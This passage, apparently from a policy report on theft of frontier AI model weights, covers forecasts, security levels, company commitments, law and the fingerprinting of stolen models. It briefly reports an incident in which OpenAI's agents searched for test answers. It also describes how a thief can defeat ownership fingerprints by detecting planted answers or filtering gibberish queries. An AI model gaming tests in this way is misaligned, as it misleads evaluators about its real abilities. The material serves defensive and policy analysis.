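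The early-2027 theft is part of a scenario, and Dean doesn't give it a probability. Some of his assumptions have held up better than others. In December 2024 he put OpenAI and Anthropic at the second level, thought Google might be at the third, and expected American companies to reach the third in 2026. The December reviews suggest he was about right. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but Moonshot and Z.ai were still publishing rival models that autumn. Dean's date for the theft depends on AI 2027's dates for powerful AI, which have since been revised.

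In Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, people bet play money on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose by the end of 2026 that its model weights had been stolen in a cyberattack. For a yes, an attack must succeed, and the company must notice it and announce the theft by that date. A theft by an employee with a portable drive might not count as a cyberattack.

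The market's 41% was almost certainly too high for such a demanding event with about seven months to go. An automated trader had bet against it when the price was around 54%, with an estimate of 25%, and later did so again with an estimate of 18%. A single bet of 78 units of play money moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%, so the market reflected the opinions of very few people. There has been no such disclosure with less than a month left, so the trader's estimates look closer to the truth.

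The 7% forecast for Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) comes from fourteen people. The question concerns a single incident in which OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers, and no one has reported any sign that they took weights. The figure is almost no help in estimating the odds of a deliberate theft by a state.

Forecasts of theft depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether the weights of any AI system from a frontier company would be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. The answer would be yes even if a business partner posted an old, small model online. Someone who gives the theft of a leading model a 40% chance should therefore give this question a much higher probability.

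### Two illustrations

The numbers in this part are invented to show how the arithmetic works. They are not estimates.

Suppose each of the five companies has a 5% chance of losing a leading model's weights in any given year, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one company loses them is then:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(5 × number of years)

This gives a 23% chance in one year and 40% in two. By the third year, the risk for the industry is close to 50%, though each company might think its own risk tolerable.

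| Yearly chance at each company | At least one theft in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 79% |

The table's figures are calculated as if thefts at different companies were independent, but the companies use much of the same software and some of the same cloud hosts, so one zero-day might open several of them at once. At a yearly rate of 5% per company, the chance of at least one theft would be 5% instead of 23% if every theft hit all five companies together, but each theft would be far worse. The real overlap is somewhere between these extremes, so the table somewhat overstates the chance of at least one theft at each rate.

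The second illustration asks how much comfort to take from the fact that nobody has confirmed a theft so far. Five companies over three years make 15 company-years. When an event hasn't happened in *n* tries, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 ÷ 15, or 20% a year for each company. (An exact calculation gives 18%.)

That limit assumes the public hears about every theft. If it hears about only some, the limit rises:

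highest plausible yearly rate = 3 ÷ (company-years × share of thefts that become known)

| Share of thefts that become known | Highest plausible yearly rate at each company |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | 40% |
| Three in ten | 67% |
| One in ten | No limit |

If three in ten thefts become known, the rule allows a theft rate of up to about 67%, or 60% by the exact calculation. If only one in ten becomes known, the rule sets no limit. At that rate of disclosure, even if thieves had robbed all five companies every year, there would be a 21% chance that nobody outside had heard of any of the 15 thefts.

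The 67% figure is the highest rate that the lack of known thefts does not rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. A rate of zero fits the same facts at least as well. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence for a lower rate. If three in ten thefts become known, the chance of hearing of none in 15 company-years is 80% at a yearly theft rate of 5% and 40% at a rate of 20%. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely beforehand should now think the lower one twice as likely as the higher.

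### The case for low odds

A leading model is hard to steal over a network because limits on outgoing data can stretch the theft to weeks or months, giving the company time to notice. Dean considers restricting the fast connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching the third level, so companies close to that level have probably done much of this already. A thief could avoid the network by having an insider copy the model onto a drive, but would have to find an insider able to do so, and perhaps two where two people must approve access.

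A would-be thief also has easier alternatives. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China's open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones. Chinese companies have also faced few consequences for distillation so far. A government minister may well prefer to wait three months for a free download than to approve a risky theft.

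A state caught stealing a model would face penalties. The United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's files, although a court had found too little evidence that the thief meant to help China's government. If a foreign government were proven to have stolen a frontier model's weights, the response would presumably be much stronger, and might include tighter limits on chips, which China needs more than it needs any one model.

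The last two arguments are reasons to think a state is less likely to attempt a theft, but both are weaker than they look. Model 2 has no free substitute, and the one for Fable 5.1 is weakest in hacking, where a spy agency would want it most. Fear of retaliation deters only a state that expects to get caught, and on the evidence so far, a careful state has little reason to expect that. The size of the file is a better defence, provided someone is monitoring network traffic.

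### The case for high odds

A thief needs to succeed only once, and can target the least protected copy of the weights. A popular model's weights are stored in every data centre that serves it, under the control of several cloud hosts. The company has to protect all those copies every day, and AI companies have had lapses that lasted for months, such as Anthropic's missing biological filters. That lapse did not involve the weights, but the people who guard them could make similar mistakes, and a patient attacker can wait for one.

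Competition makes these lapses hard to fix. Strong security costs money and slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic describes this collective action problem in the current version of its safety policy. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The current one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Neuberger's complaint about spending is what one would expect in an industry with this problem.

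Dean thought a company would need about twelve months to get from the third level to the fifth, even with a government treating it as a top priority. No government is doing that at the end of 2026, so the leading companies will probably remain vulnerable to attack by states through at least 2027, while their models become more useful to steal.

The arguments for high and low odds of a major theft are about equally strong over a single year. Over three years, the argument for high odds is stronger, because limits on traffic have to hold the whole time and unreleased models are becoming more valuable.

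### A range for each kind of asset

The earlier estimates for weights were an 80% to 95% chance of a serious attempt within three years and a 30% to 70% chance that it succeeds. Multiplying them gives a 24% to 67% chance of a successful theft within three years. That matches a yearly risk of 2% to 7% at each company, which implies a chance of about 10% to 30% across all the companies in the first year. Dean's workshop experts would probably choose a higher figure. The lower end is consistent with limits on traffic working well and most states settling for open-weight models.

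Theft is less likely for a model that the company keeps to itself, because fewer copies exist and the company need not put them in data centres that serve the public. But a state would want to steal that model most, so the difference in likelihood may not be large. There is no difference when the company uses the same weights for a private model and a public one, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Research secrets are much more likely to leak than model weights. Dean says a useful secret might take up a kilobyte, while a model takes up 2 terabytes, and thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get the secret. He assumes that 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading company's best secrets pass them to a rival state, roughly the share of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. He assumes the share peaks at 1% in 2026, when about 2,000 people have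 access, which would mean 20 leakers at one company.

At least one leaker would be likely even if Dean's estimate of twenty, which rests on a single historical comparison, is much too high. If only one employee in a thousand leaked, the chance of at least one leaker among 2,000 would still be 86%. It is less clear how much such a person could pass on, since one researcher may know a valuable technique without knowing everything needed to build a frontier model.

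The likelihood of code theft falls between that of weights and that of secrets. Code is small enough to send out in seconds, and three researchers reached a private OpenAI repository in under 72 hours, but a thief would need a large part of the training code for it to be useful. Discoveries are also small, and a company has to share many of them. For example, software maintainers can't fix flaws until they are told about them. But a company can restrict a method for breaking encryption to a handful of people. There is the least evidence about theft of training data.

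The table gives the chance that a capable outsider obtains the asset from at least one of the five companies, whether or not anyone finds out. The ranges in every row but the first are judgements, not calculations.

| Asset | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of any leading closed model | 10–30% | 25–65% |
| Weights of a model the public can't use | 5–20% | 15–50% |
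| A large part of the training or serving code | 30–70% | 60–90% |
| At least one important research secret | 80–95% | Over 95% |
| Most of the research behind a frontier model | 10–35% | 25–65% |
| Training data that would be hard to replace | 15–45% | 30–75% |
| Unrepaired flaws or other valuable discoveries | 25–60% | 50–85% |

A theft that the public learns about is much less likely. If three in ten weight thefts become known, the chance of a publicly confirmed one by the end of 2029 is about 7% to 20%. So over the next three years, probably no company will announce that its best model was stolen, though a foreign intelligence agency could still have a copy.

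## What stronger security would cost and how much it would help

AI companies could make theft less likely with defences that security specialists can already describe. Paying for equipment would probably be a smaller burden than the restrictions on researchers, who under most of these defences would need permission to copy files, run new code or connect to a machine.

### What each defence does

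| Defence | Route it closes or narrows | What it can't stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Bribed or threatened staff; stolen logins | The few who still have access | Researchers depend on others to run things for them |
| Approval by two people | One insider, or one stolen login, acting alone | Two insiders working together | Delay, above all in an emergency |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Sending terabytes over the network | Small files; a drive in somebody's bag | Harder to serve many customers or train across several sites |
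| Approved software only | Malicious or careless programs near the weights | Flaws in the approved programs | Someone must test every new program first |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use | A dishonest administrator or a hacked host computer | Flaws in the chip; many physical attacks | New chips and more complicated software |
| Isolated networks | Attacks from the internet | Insiders; infected data or equipment that staff bring in | Moving data in and out by hand |
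| Supplier checks | Tampered parts and infected code | A trusted supplier that turns bad later | Fewer suppliers and slower purchases |
| Physical security | Intruders, hidden microphones, stolen drives | Remote attacks | Special buildings, guards and escorts |

Defences work best in combination, especially when they depend on different people and different software. Suppose two barriers each stop 80% of intruders. If they fail independently, only 4% of intruders get past both, but if the same stolen login opens both, 20% do. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on the links between a company's sites. It is the first draft of a standard that companies and security specialists are developing together.

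Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while in use still has gaps. Ideally, only the AI chip could decrypt the weights, so an intruder who took over the computer around it would see nothing useful. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and the makers of such chips don't claim that the chips withstand physical attacks. Current chips also can't prevent an intruder from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights.

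Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical answer, a sealed device that holds the weights and can only run inference. It would have no operating system and accept very few commands, so an attacker would have much less to attack. But it is only a proposal, and it would have to contain a full AI chip, whereas the tamper-resistant modules that banks and others use today contain much simpler chips.

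### From SL3 to SL5

A company at SL3 can work much like any other technology company, apart from strict rules about one set of files. At SL4, however, RAND's benchmark treats software and general-purpose hardware as untrustworthy at the most critical points, so the company has to build its limits into specialised hardware, which may mean rearranging its data centres. Its security staff also need the power to refuse requests from other departments, and preventing leaks takes priority over other goals.

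SL5 goes further by banning outside devices from the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. The company also keeps no backup method of recovering its encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. If the keys are lost, the company can no longer decrypt that copy of the weights.

Under the draft standard, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and cut off from most of an already isolated network. Researchers who want to fine-tune the model or study its internal workings couldn't run new code immediately, because every program needs testing and a digital signature before it can run in the enclave. They would work in windowless, radio-shielded rooms without wireless devices. Two people with the company's highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs an escort.

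Text, code and images from outside have to be screened in a separate area, in case an attacker has planted something in them to corrupt the model. This takes time, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

Some research could move faster because the draft lets AI models write and run experiments in confined machines outside the enclaves, without a full human review of the code. The draft allows this because it is intended mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. An isolated network suits such a company fairly well, since the model's most valuable work happens inside the company and doesn't require a connection to customers.

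The protection would be much weaker if the company also ran the same weights in ordinary data centres to serve customers, as Anthropic does with the weights that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share.

Isolation would also make it hard to train one model at several sites. Under the draft, any transfer above an enclave's traffic limit has to travel on an encrypted drive. A full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model would fit on one drive, but a training run normally updates the weights many times an hour. If couriers exchanged drives once a day, each site would train for a day without the others' updates. Thiergart and colleagues mention a daily exchange as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, and accept that training across distant sites may prove impossible under their rules.

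Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Gekker and colleagues think AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. The taskforce behind the draft wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, with each company able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Dean forecast that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year if a government made it a top priority.

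These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the taskforce assumes that companies start on the slowest parts now. A chip maker needs years to add a security feature, and a company can't easily add shielding to a finished data centre. But no company has reached SL5, so all of these estimates are guesses.

The benefit is just as uncertain. The earlier estimate gave a 24% to 67% chance that somebody steals a leading model's weights within three years. If every leading company reached SL4 and that halved a state's chance of success, the range would fall to about 12% to 33%. But SL4 should stop only a state's standard operations, so it might do much less to protect the model a state wants most.

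### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic has tested some of these ideas and published deadlines for others in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The roadmap records each change to its goals, though the public version omits details that could help an attacker. One goal was to find out how the company would operate under extreme security.

On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of that project from mid-May to the end of September to free resources for more ordinary improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. This doubt matters because both RAND's SL5 benchmark and the draft standard depend on isolation.

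By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototypes of isolated environments and run some of its real work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". But the prototypes lacked matching physical security, and Anthropic did not publish the productivity loss it measured. The update makes isolation look more practical than it did in May, at least for software, but Anthropic did not say that its doubts had gone.

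A second project checks that answers come from the intended set of weights. To do this, Anthropic now adds digital signatures to all tokens that pass between its internal systems. So far the signatures have detected one harmless glitch. They wouldn't stop a thief from copying a model, but they could reveal that somebody had secretly altered or replaced it.

Anthropic's broadest goal is to harden its systems generally by 1 July 2027. It aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements, reasoning that security depends on the weakest link. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it was building more of its own. By 1 January 2027, it also wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI models would search for suspicious behaviour by people or other models. Such records might have shortened the eleven months in which its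 biological filters were missing.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, when they would be most worth stealing. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the hardening is several months later. Even if finished on time, the hardening would not amount to SL5.

### What other companies promise

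Google recommends a security level for each dangerous ability that a model might acquire. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced these levels to identify where protection against theft matters most. The April 2026 version of its framework added a stricter standard called "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If Google's levels still follow RAND's scale, as they did in earlier versions, this standard is below SL3.

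Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company use less than the recommended level of security. Google may judge its security adequate because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models.

The documents that OpenAI, Meta and xAI published in 2025 vary in how specific they are:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a "High" standard of security for models with highly dangerous abilities. For the next category, "Critical", OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out what security would be enough.
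- Meta's Frontier AI Framework would stop development of a model that posed a critical risk, limit access to a few experts and protect it from theft, as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework describes its security as sufficient against a motivated thief who isn't a state.

xAI's promise is the easiest to understand, because it names the attacker. It is also close to what Anthropic says about its own security, which doesn't cover states either. Meta's promise is hard to break, since the company can decide for itself what is commercially practicable.

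Twelve companies have published frontier AI safety policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds provisions on accountability and on updating the policy in all twelve. The companies differ in how firmly they commit themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

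These scores cover risk management in general, not only security, and they measure what a company has written down. A company with a vague policy could still have strong security, but outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its commitments when they are worded with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

### Why a company has little reason to go first

Security that slows research costs a company some of its lead every year, while a theft might cost it the lead only once, or never. A rough rule compares the two:

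largest slowdown worth accepting = fall in the yearly chance of theft × months of lead a theft would cost ÷ 12

If a company has a 5% yearly chance of theft and a six-month lead over the likely thief, it would lose an average of about nine days of that lead a year to theft. Perfect security would therefore be worth slowing research by up to 2.5%, or about nine days a year. If it slowed research by 10%, the company would lose more than a month every year.

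The rule leaves out lost sales and embarrassment, and counting them would justify somewhat more security. It also leaves out most of the harm to other people, such as victims of attacks carried out with the stolen model. Gekker and colleagues likewise argue, without giving numbers, that each further layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society rather than to the company that pays.

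The benefit to society is also small if only one company acts. In the earlier illustration, five companies with a 5% yearly risk each had a 23% chance of at least one theft in a year. If one of them cut its risk to 1%, that chance would fall only to 19%. If all five did so, it would fall to 5%. The gain from one company's effort may be even smaller, because a thief can turn to an easier target.

Google argues in its framework that some protections would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar ones. That is correct, but it is in tension with the rule that lets Google judge its security against other developers'. If every company compares itself with its rivals, they can all keep security low and each call it adequate. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk this way, and warn that the practice could weaken standards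 across the industry. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to do so openly and to remain more careful than the rival.

RAND studied security rules in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, where government agencies or industry bodies had imposed common standards because they believed market forces wouldn't produce enough security. These regimes used both rewards and penalties to give companies a reason to invest in it. A common standard for AI would keep companies that tightened security from falling behind others covered by the standard, but they could still fall behind foreign competitors. The United States would have to accept some loss of speed relative to China in exchange for a lower chance of China stealing a finished model.

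### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about 13 minutes, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

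SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovered a spy agency had copied its weights might not have to report the theft under that law.

European rules are stricter on this point. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They also have to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which is roughly the list for SL3. If they suffer a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, they must report it within five days of learning of it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter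 on safety and security. (A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but can choose another way to show that it does.)

In *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed a tougher American law. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to do the following:

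- maintain a security programme against both outsiders and insiders
- hire or organise testers to attack their defences regularly, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness the testers found
- report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it or having good reason to believe it had happened

Unlike SB 53, the proposal covers thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. The public might still not hear of them, because the reports would be exempt from disclosure laws. The proposal also sets no minimum security level. It calls for protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise", and companies and regulators could argue for years about what that means.

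In early December 2026, members of Congress were promoting three main proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The regulator would make theft harder only if it examined companies' security as well as their models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies. They could notice weak security that outsiders can't see, but they would also be more insiders for a foreign agency to try to recruit. Anthropic's June proposal would require outside evaluators with privileged access to protect that access accordingly.

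A lighter option is a voluntary standard from NIST, which *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends as a way to give companies clear guidance without rigid mandates. This would help a company that wants better security but doesn't know where to begin, though not one that knows what to do and holds back for fear of falling behind.

Somebody would have to check compliance with any of these rules. RAND's reviewers rated OpenAI and Anthropic without seeing their internal systems, so Anthropic could dispute the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to confidential information, much as accountants have. The first of their four levels of assurance corresponds to the best current practice, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but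 nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

### The case for and against government help

Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that no company can find out alone. They can warn a company that a particular group is targeting it, or that a spy works at one of its suppliers. Government hackers can also test a company's defences with methods that commercial testers don't have. This government help is probably the most useful available, because it addresses the attackers that companies admit they can't stop, and it needn't slow research much.

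Governments could also provide secure sites and money. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories already protect nuclear secrets. Nevo wants a national sprint to SL5. Since the public would get much of the benefit, there is a fair argument for sharing the cost, although taxpayers may object to subsidising some of the world's richest companies. Requiring the companies to meet SL3 at their own expense first would answer part of that objection.

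Some of the people who recommend government spending would gain from it. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers and governments, and those two co-authors helped found it. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Their financial interest is still a reason to be careful with their estimate that private companies can't achieve SL5 alone.

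Delay is a more practical objection. Agencies can share classified warnings only with people who have security clearances, and the background checks for clearances take time. Partnerships of this kind in other fields often last more than twenty years, according to Gekker and colleagues, but a leading AI model may be out of date within a year. An agency that took six months to approve each change to a data centre would be a serious obstacle.

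Working with the government in secret also carries risks. A full report on a company's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief, and governments lose secrets too, as the National Security Agency did when the Shadow Brokers published its hacking tools. Classification could keep the public, and even other AI companies, from learning about a theft. A closer partnership also gives the government more power over the company, including the power to take the model for its own purposes.

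The hardest objections concern vetting. Ordinary background checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment. A government investigation can also cover debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph test. Gekker and colleagues think parts of this process could help AI companies identify employees whom a foreign agency could bribe or blackmail. They also warn that excessive restrictions could slow research and put off the best candidates.

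Even a good check would flag many innocent people. At Dean's assumed rate of one leaker in 200, a company with 2,000 employees in sensitive jobs would have 10. Suppose a check catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 8 leakers and about 100 innocent employees. AI companies employ many foreign-born researchers, so if the check relied on foreign relatives and travel, most of those 100 would probably be foreign-born. The United States also normally reserves full security clearances for its own citizens, so requiring them would exclude many of these researchers from the most important work, even those who passed the check.

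Such a check would also miss employees who leak because of their beliefs or who don't know whom they are helping. Two-person approval and copy-prevention software work against any insider, regardless of where they were born, and a company can use them without accusing anyone.

Companies can largely avoid choosing between security and fairness when protecting weights by giving fewer people access to them. If only 30 people could copy the file, the same check would wrongly flag one or two, and the company could investigate those cases properly. Restricting access wouldn't work for research secrets, because far more people need them. To protect those, a company would have to investigate thousands of employees or compartmentalise its research.

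## What can be done after a theft

A company may suspect a theft because its records show somebody copying the weights, or because a new service elsewhere gives answers much like its model's. Either clue can mislead, because the intruder may have failed to get the file out, and the similar service may be running a model distilled from the original.

### Recognising the model

The simplest test of whether a model is a stolen copy uses fingerprints, which are secret questions paired with answers that the developer trains into the model before release. The owner needs only some of the fingerprints to work. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each of ten secret questions, independently, the chance that it gets three or more right is about 1 in 9,000. A thief who removes seven of the ten fingerprints could therefore still be caught.

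A developer that did not plant a fingerprint in its model before the theft can look for one afterward, because it still has the original. A program searches for strings of text that make this model, and no other, give a chosen answer. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports that one early method of this kind misses fine-tuned or compressed copies. The paper proposes limiting the model to a few possible answers and checking whether a small change to the question makes an unlikely answer likely.

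Some fingerprints are accidental. In 2024 outsiders noticed that a model called Llama3-V could read characters from ancient Chinese bamboo slips. MiniCPM's developers had taught their own model this skill with unpublished data. Llama3-V's makers, who had not credited MiniCPM, withdrew their model.

These methods work much less well against a thief who is trying to defeat them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) simulates a thief who sells access to a stolen model and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but not which questions the owner will ask. A model gives planted answers with unusually high probability, so the thief's software can detect them and make the model answer differently. Other methods use questions that look like gibberish, which the software can filter out. Ordinary customers would notice little difference from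 either countermeasure.

Researchers attacked ten fingerprinting methods, which let an owner identify a copy of a model by asking it certain questions. For eight of the methods, every question failed. For the other two, 94% and 65% failed. The method with the 65% failure rate puts a faint statistical pattern into the model's choice of words on certain subjects. An owner with many questions might still recognise a copy from the roughly one third of its questions that worked.

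Developers of fingerprints often report that their methods survive fine-tuning, but most have tested only mild changes. For example, *iSeal* (2025) tests a fingerprint that needs a secret key by fine-tuning the model on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, but a thief with a thousand chips could change the model far more than this.

A newer method may be harder to defeat. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes training a model to arrange its conclusions in private patterns when it answers questions on a chosen subject. The owner combines evidence from the answers to many ordinary questions, so a thief can't hide the theft by suppressing a single odd answer. The patterns reportedly survive fine-tuning, compression and distillation, which would help to catch a company that hid a stolen model and sold only a model distilled from it. But Nasery and colleagues' attacks came a year earlier,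 so we don't know how well this method would resist them.

Comparing weights is more reliable than asking the suspect model questions, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that long further training, or removing parts of the network, can change the weights enough to hide their origin. The owner would also need access to the suspect's weights, which a company accused of theft won't hand over voluntarily. Answers to secret questions may therefore be most useful for persuading a judge to order an inspection.

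If an intelligence agency keeps its stolen copy on a closed network, the owner cannot query or inspect it. Evidence of the theft would then have to come from the owner's records, a defector or a spy.

### What the law protects

Copyright probably doesn't protect stolen weights, though it does protect code that people wrote. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, weights come from training rather than from a human author, and bare numbers are unlikely to qualify for a patent either. In 2023, Meta sent copyright notices asking websites to remove LLaMA, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

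Trade secret law fits better because it doesn't require an author. According to National Law Review, the owner has to show that the information is valuable because others don't know it, and that the owner made reasonable efforts to keep it confidential. The owner also has to show that somebody acquired or used the secret wrongfully. Nolan and Fitzgerald's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* quotes the legal definition of "improper means", which includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage, and so covers hacking into a company's servers to copy its weights.

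Efforts can be "reasonable" without being enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. A company near SL3 should meet the "reasonable" standard even if a state gets through its defences, but a company that left its weights on an open server might not.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can order the thief to stop using the secret and pay damages. It can triple the damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, it can have officers seize the stolen material without warning the other side. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it, so it may still be able to sue over a theft that went unnoticed for years.

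Criminal cases fall under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which has two main offences. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent it controls. Because of this difference, the judge in Linwei Ding's case upheld his convictions for theft of trade secrets but threw out those for economic espionage.

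The fines can be large enough to matter even to an AI company. A court can fine an organisation convicted of economic espionage up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the thief avoided, so the fine for stealing a model that cost $1 billion to develop could reach $3 billion.

### How far a court order reaches

US courts have the most power over a thief that wants American customers. In 2024, a US appeals court let Motorola collect damages for radios that the Chinese company Hytera had built with Motorola's stolen code and sold around the world. The court could count foreign sales because Hytera had also marketed the radios in the United States. A company that sold a stolen model would run a similar risk, and American cloud hosts and app stores would probably drop it once a court ruled against it.

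A border ban would be less useful. The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen trade secrets, but in 2015 an appeals court ruled that this power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet. A foreign service could therefore send a stolen model's answers to American customers, and the commission could not stop it. The owner would have to go to an ordinary court instead.

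American courts can't force a foreign intelligence agency to return stolen model weights or code. Foreign governments are immune from most lawsuits in the United States, and their police won't search their own intelligence agencies. Even if a government agreed to delete its copy, it could keep another, and the owner would have no way to check.

After a public leak, the owner can still sue whoever leaked the weights, but the weights are no longer much of a secret once anyone can download them. An owner who finds the file online therefore has to get it removed within hours, before copies spread, and the LLaMA leak suggests that this usually fails.

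### Whether distillation is theft

American officials and companies often describe distillation as theft, but it is hard to fit into trade secret law. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that a model's ordinary answers aren't secret, since anyone with an account can get them. Trade secret law also lets people take apart a product they obtained honestly to find out how it works.

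Companies can reply that distillers don't obtain the product honestly. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that distillers agree to terms of service that forbid this use and then break them. The article also suggests that distillation differs from buying a machine and opening it up, because it extracts something the owner chose not to release. Companies can also reply that the volume of copying matters. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court allowed a claim against people who had copied insurance quotes in bulk, even though anybody could ask for a single quote. Sokhansanj thinks that case doesn't apply to distillation, because it involved a private database and alleged copying of code.

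Sokhansanj accepts that the argument would be different if distillers could get the model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence in July 2026 that this was happening. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. A trade secret claim limited to the hidden reasoning would therefore be considerably stronger than one over ordinary answers. Toner suggested in the Senate that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation might also count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

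Courts have given little guidance on this question. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued a Canadian rival for allegedly extracting information from its system. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) presented the case as a test of the question. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, while its breach of contract claim survived a motion to dismiss.

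The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may offer a better route. Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under the Act. But distillers often return under false names after a company bans them. Sokhansanj thinks this could violate the Act, because they are getting around a barrier and not just misusing access they were given.

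| Claim | Against someone who stole the weights | Against a distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Strong | Weak for ordinary answers, better for hidden reasoning |
| Copyright | Weak for weights, strong for code that people wrote | Weak |
| Breach of contract | Strong against staff and partners; no use against an outside hacker | Fairly strong, if the owner can reach the distiller |
| Computer fraud | Strong if the thief broke in | Possible if the distiller evaded a ban |

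A company sued for breach of contract can also argue that federal copyright law overrides terms restricting the use of uncopyrighted text. And a judgment is worth little against a company in China with no property in the United States.

### What the US government did in 2026

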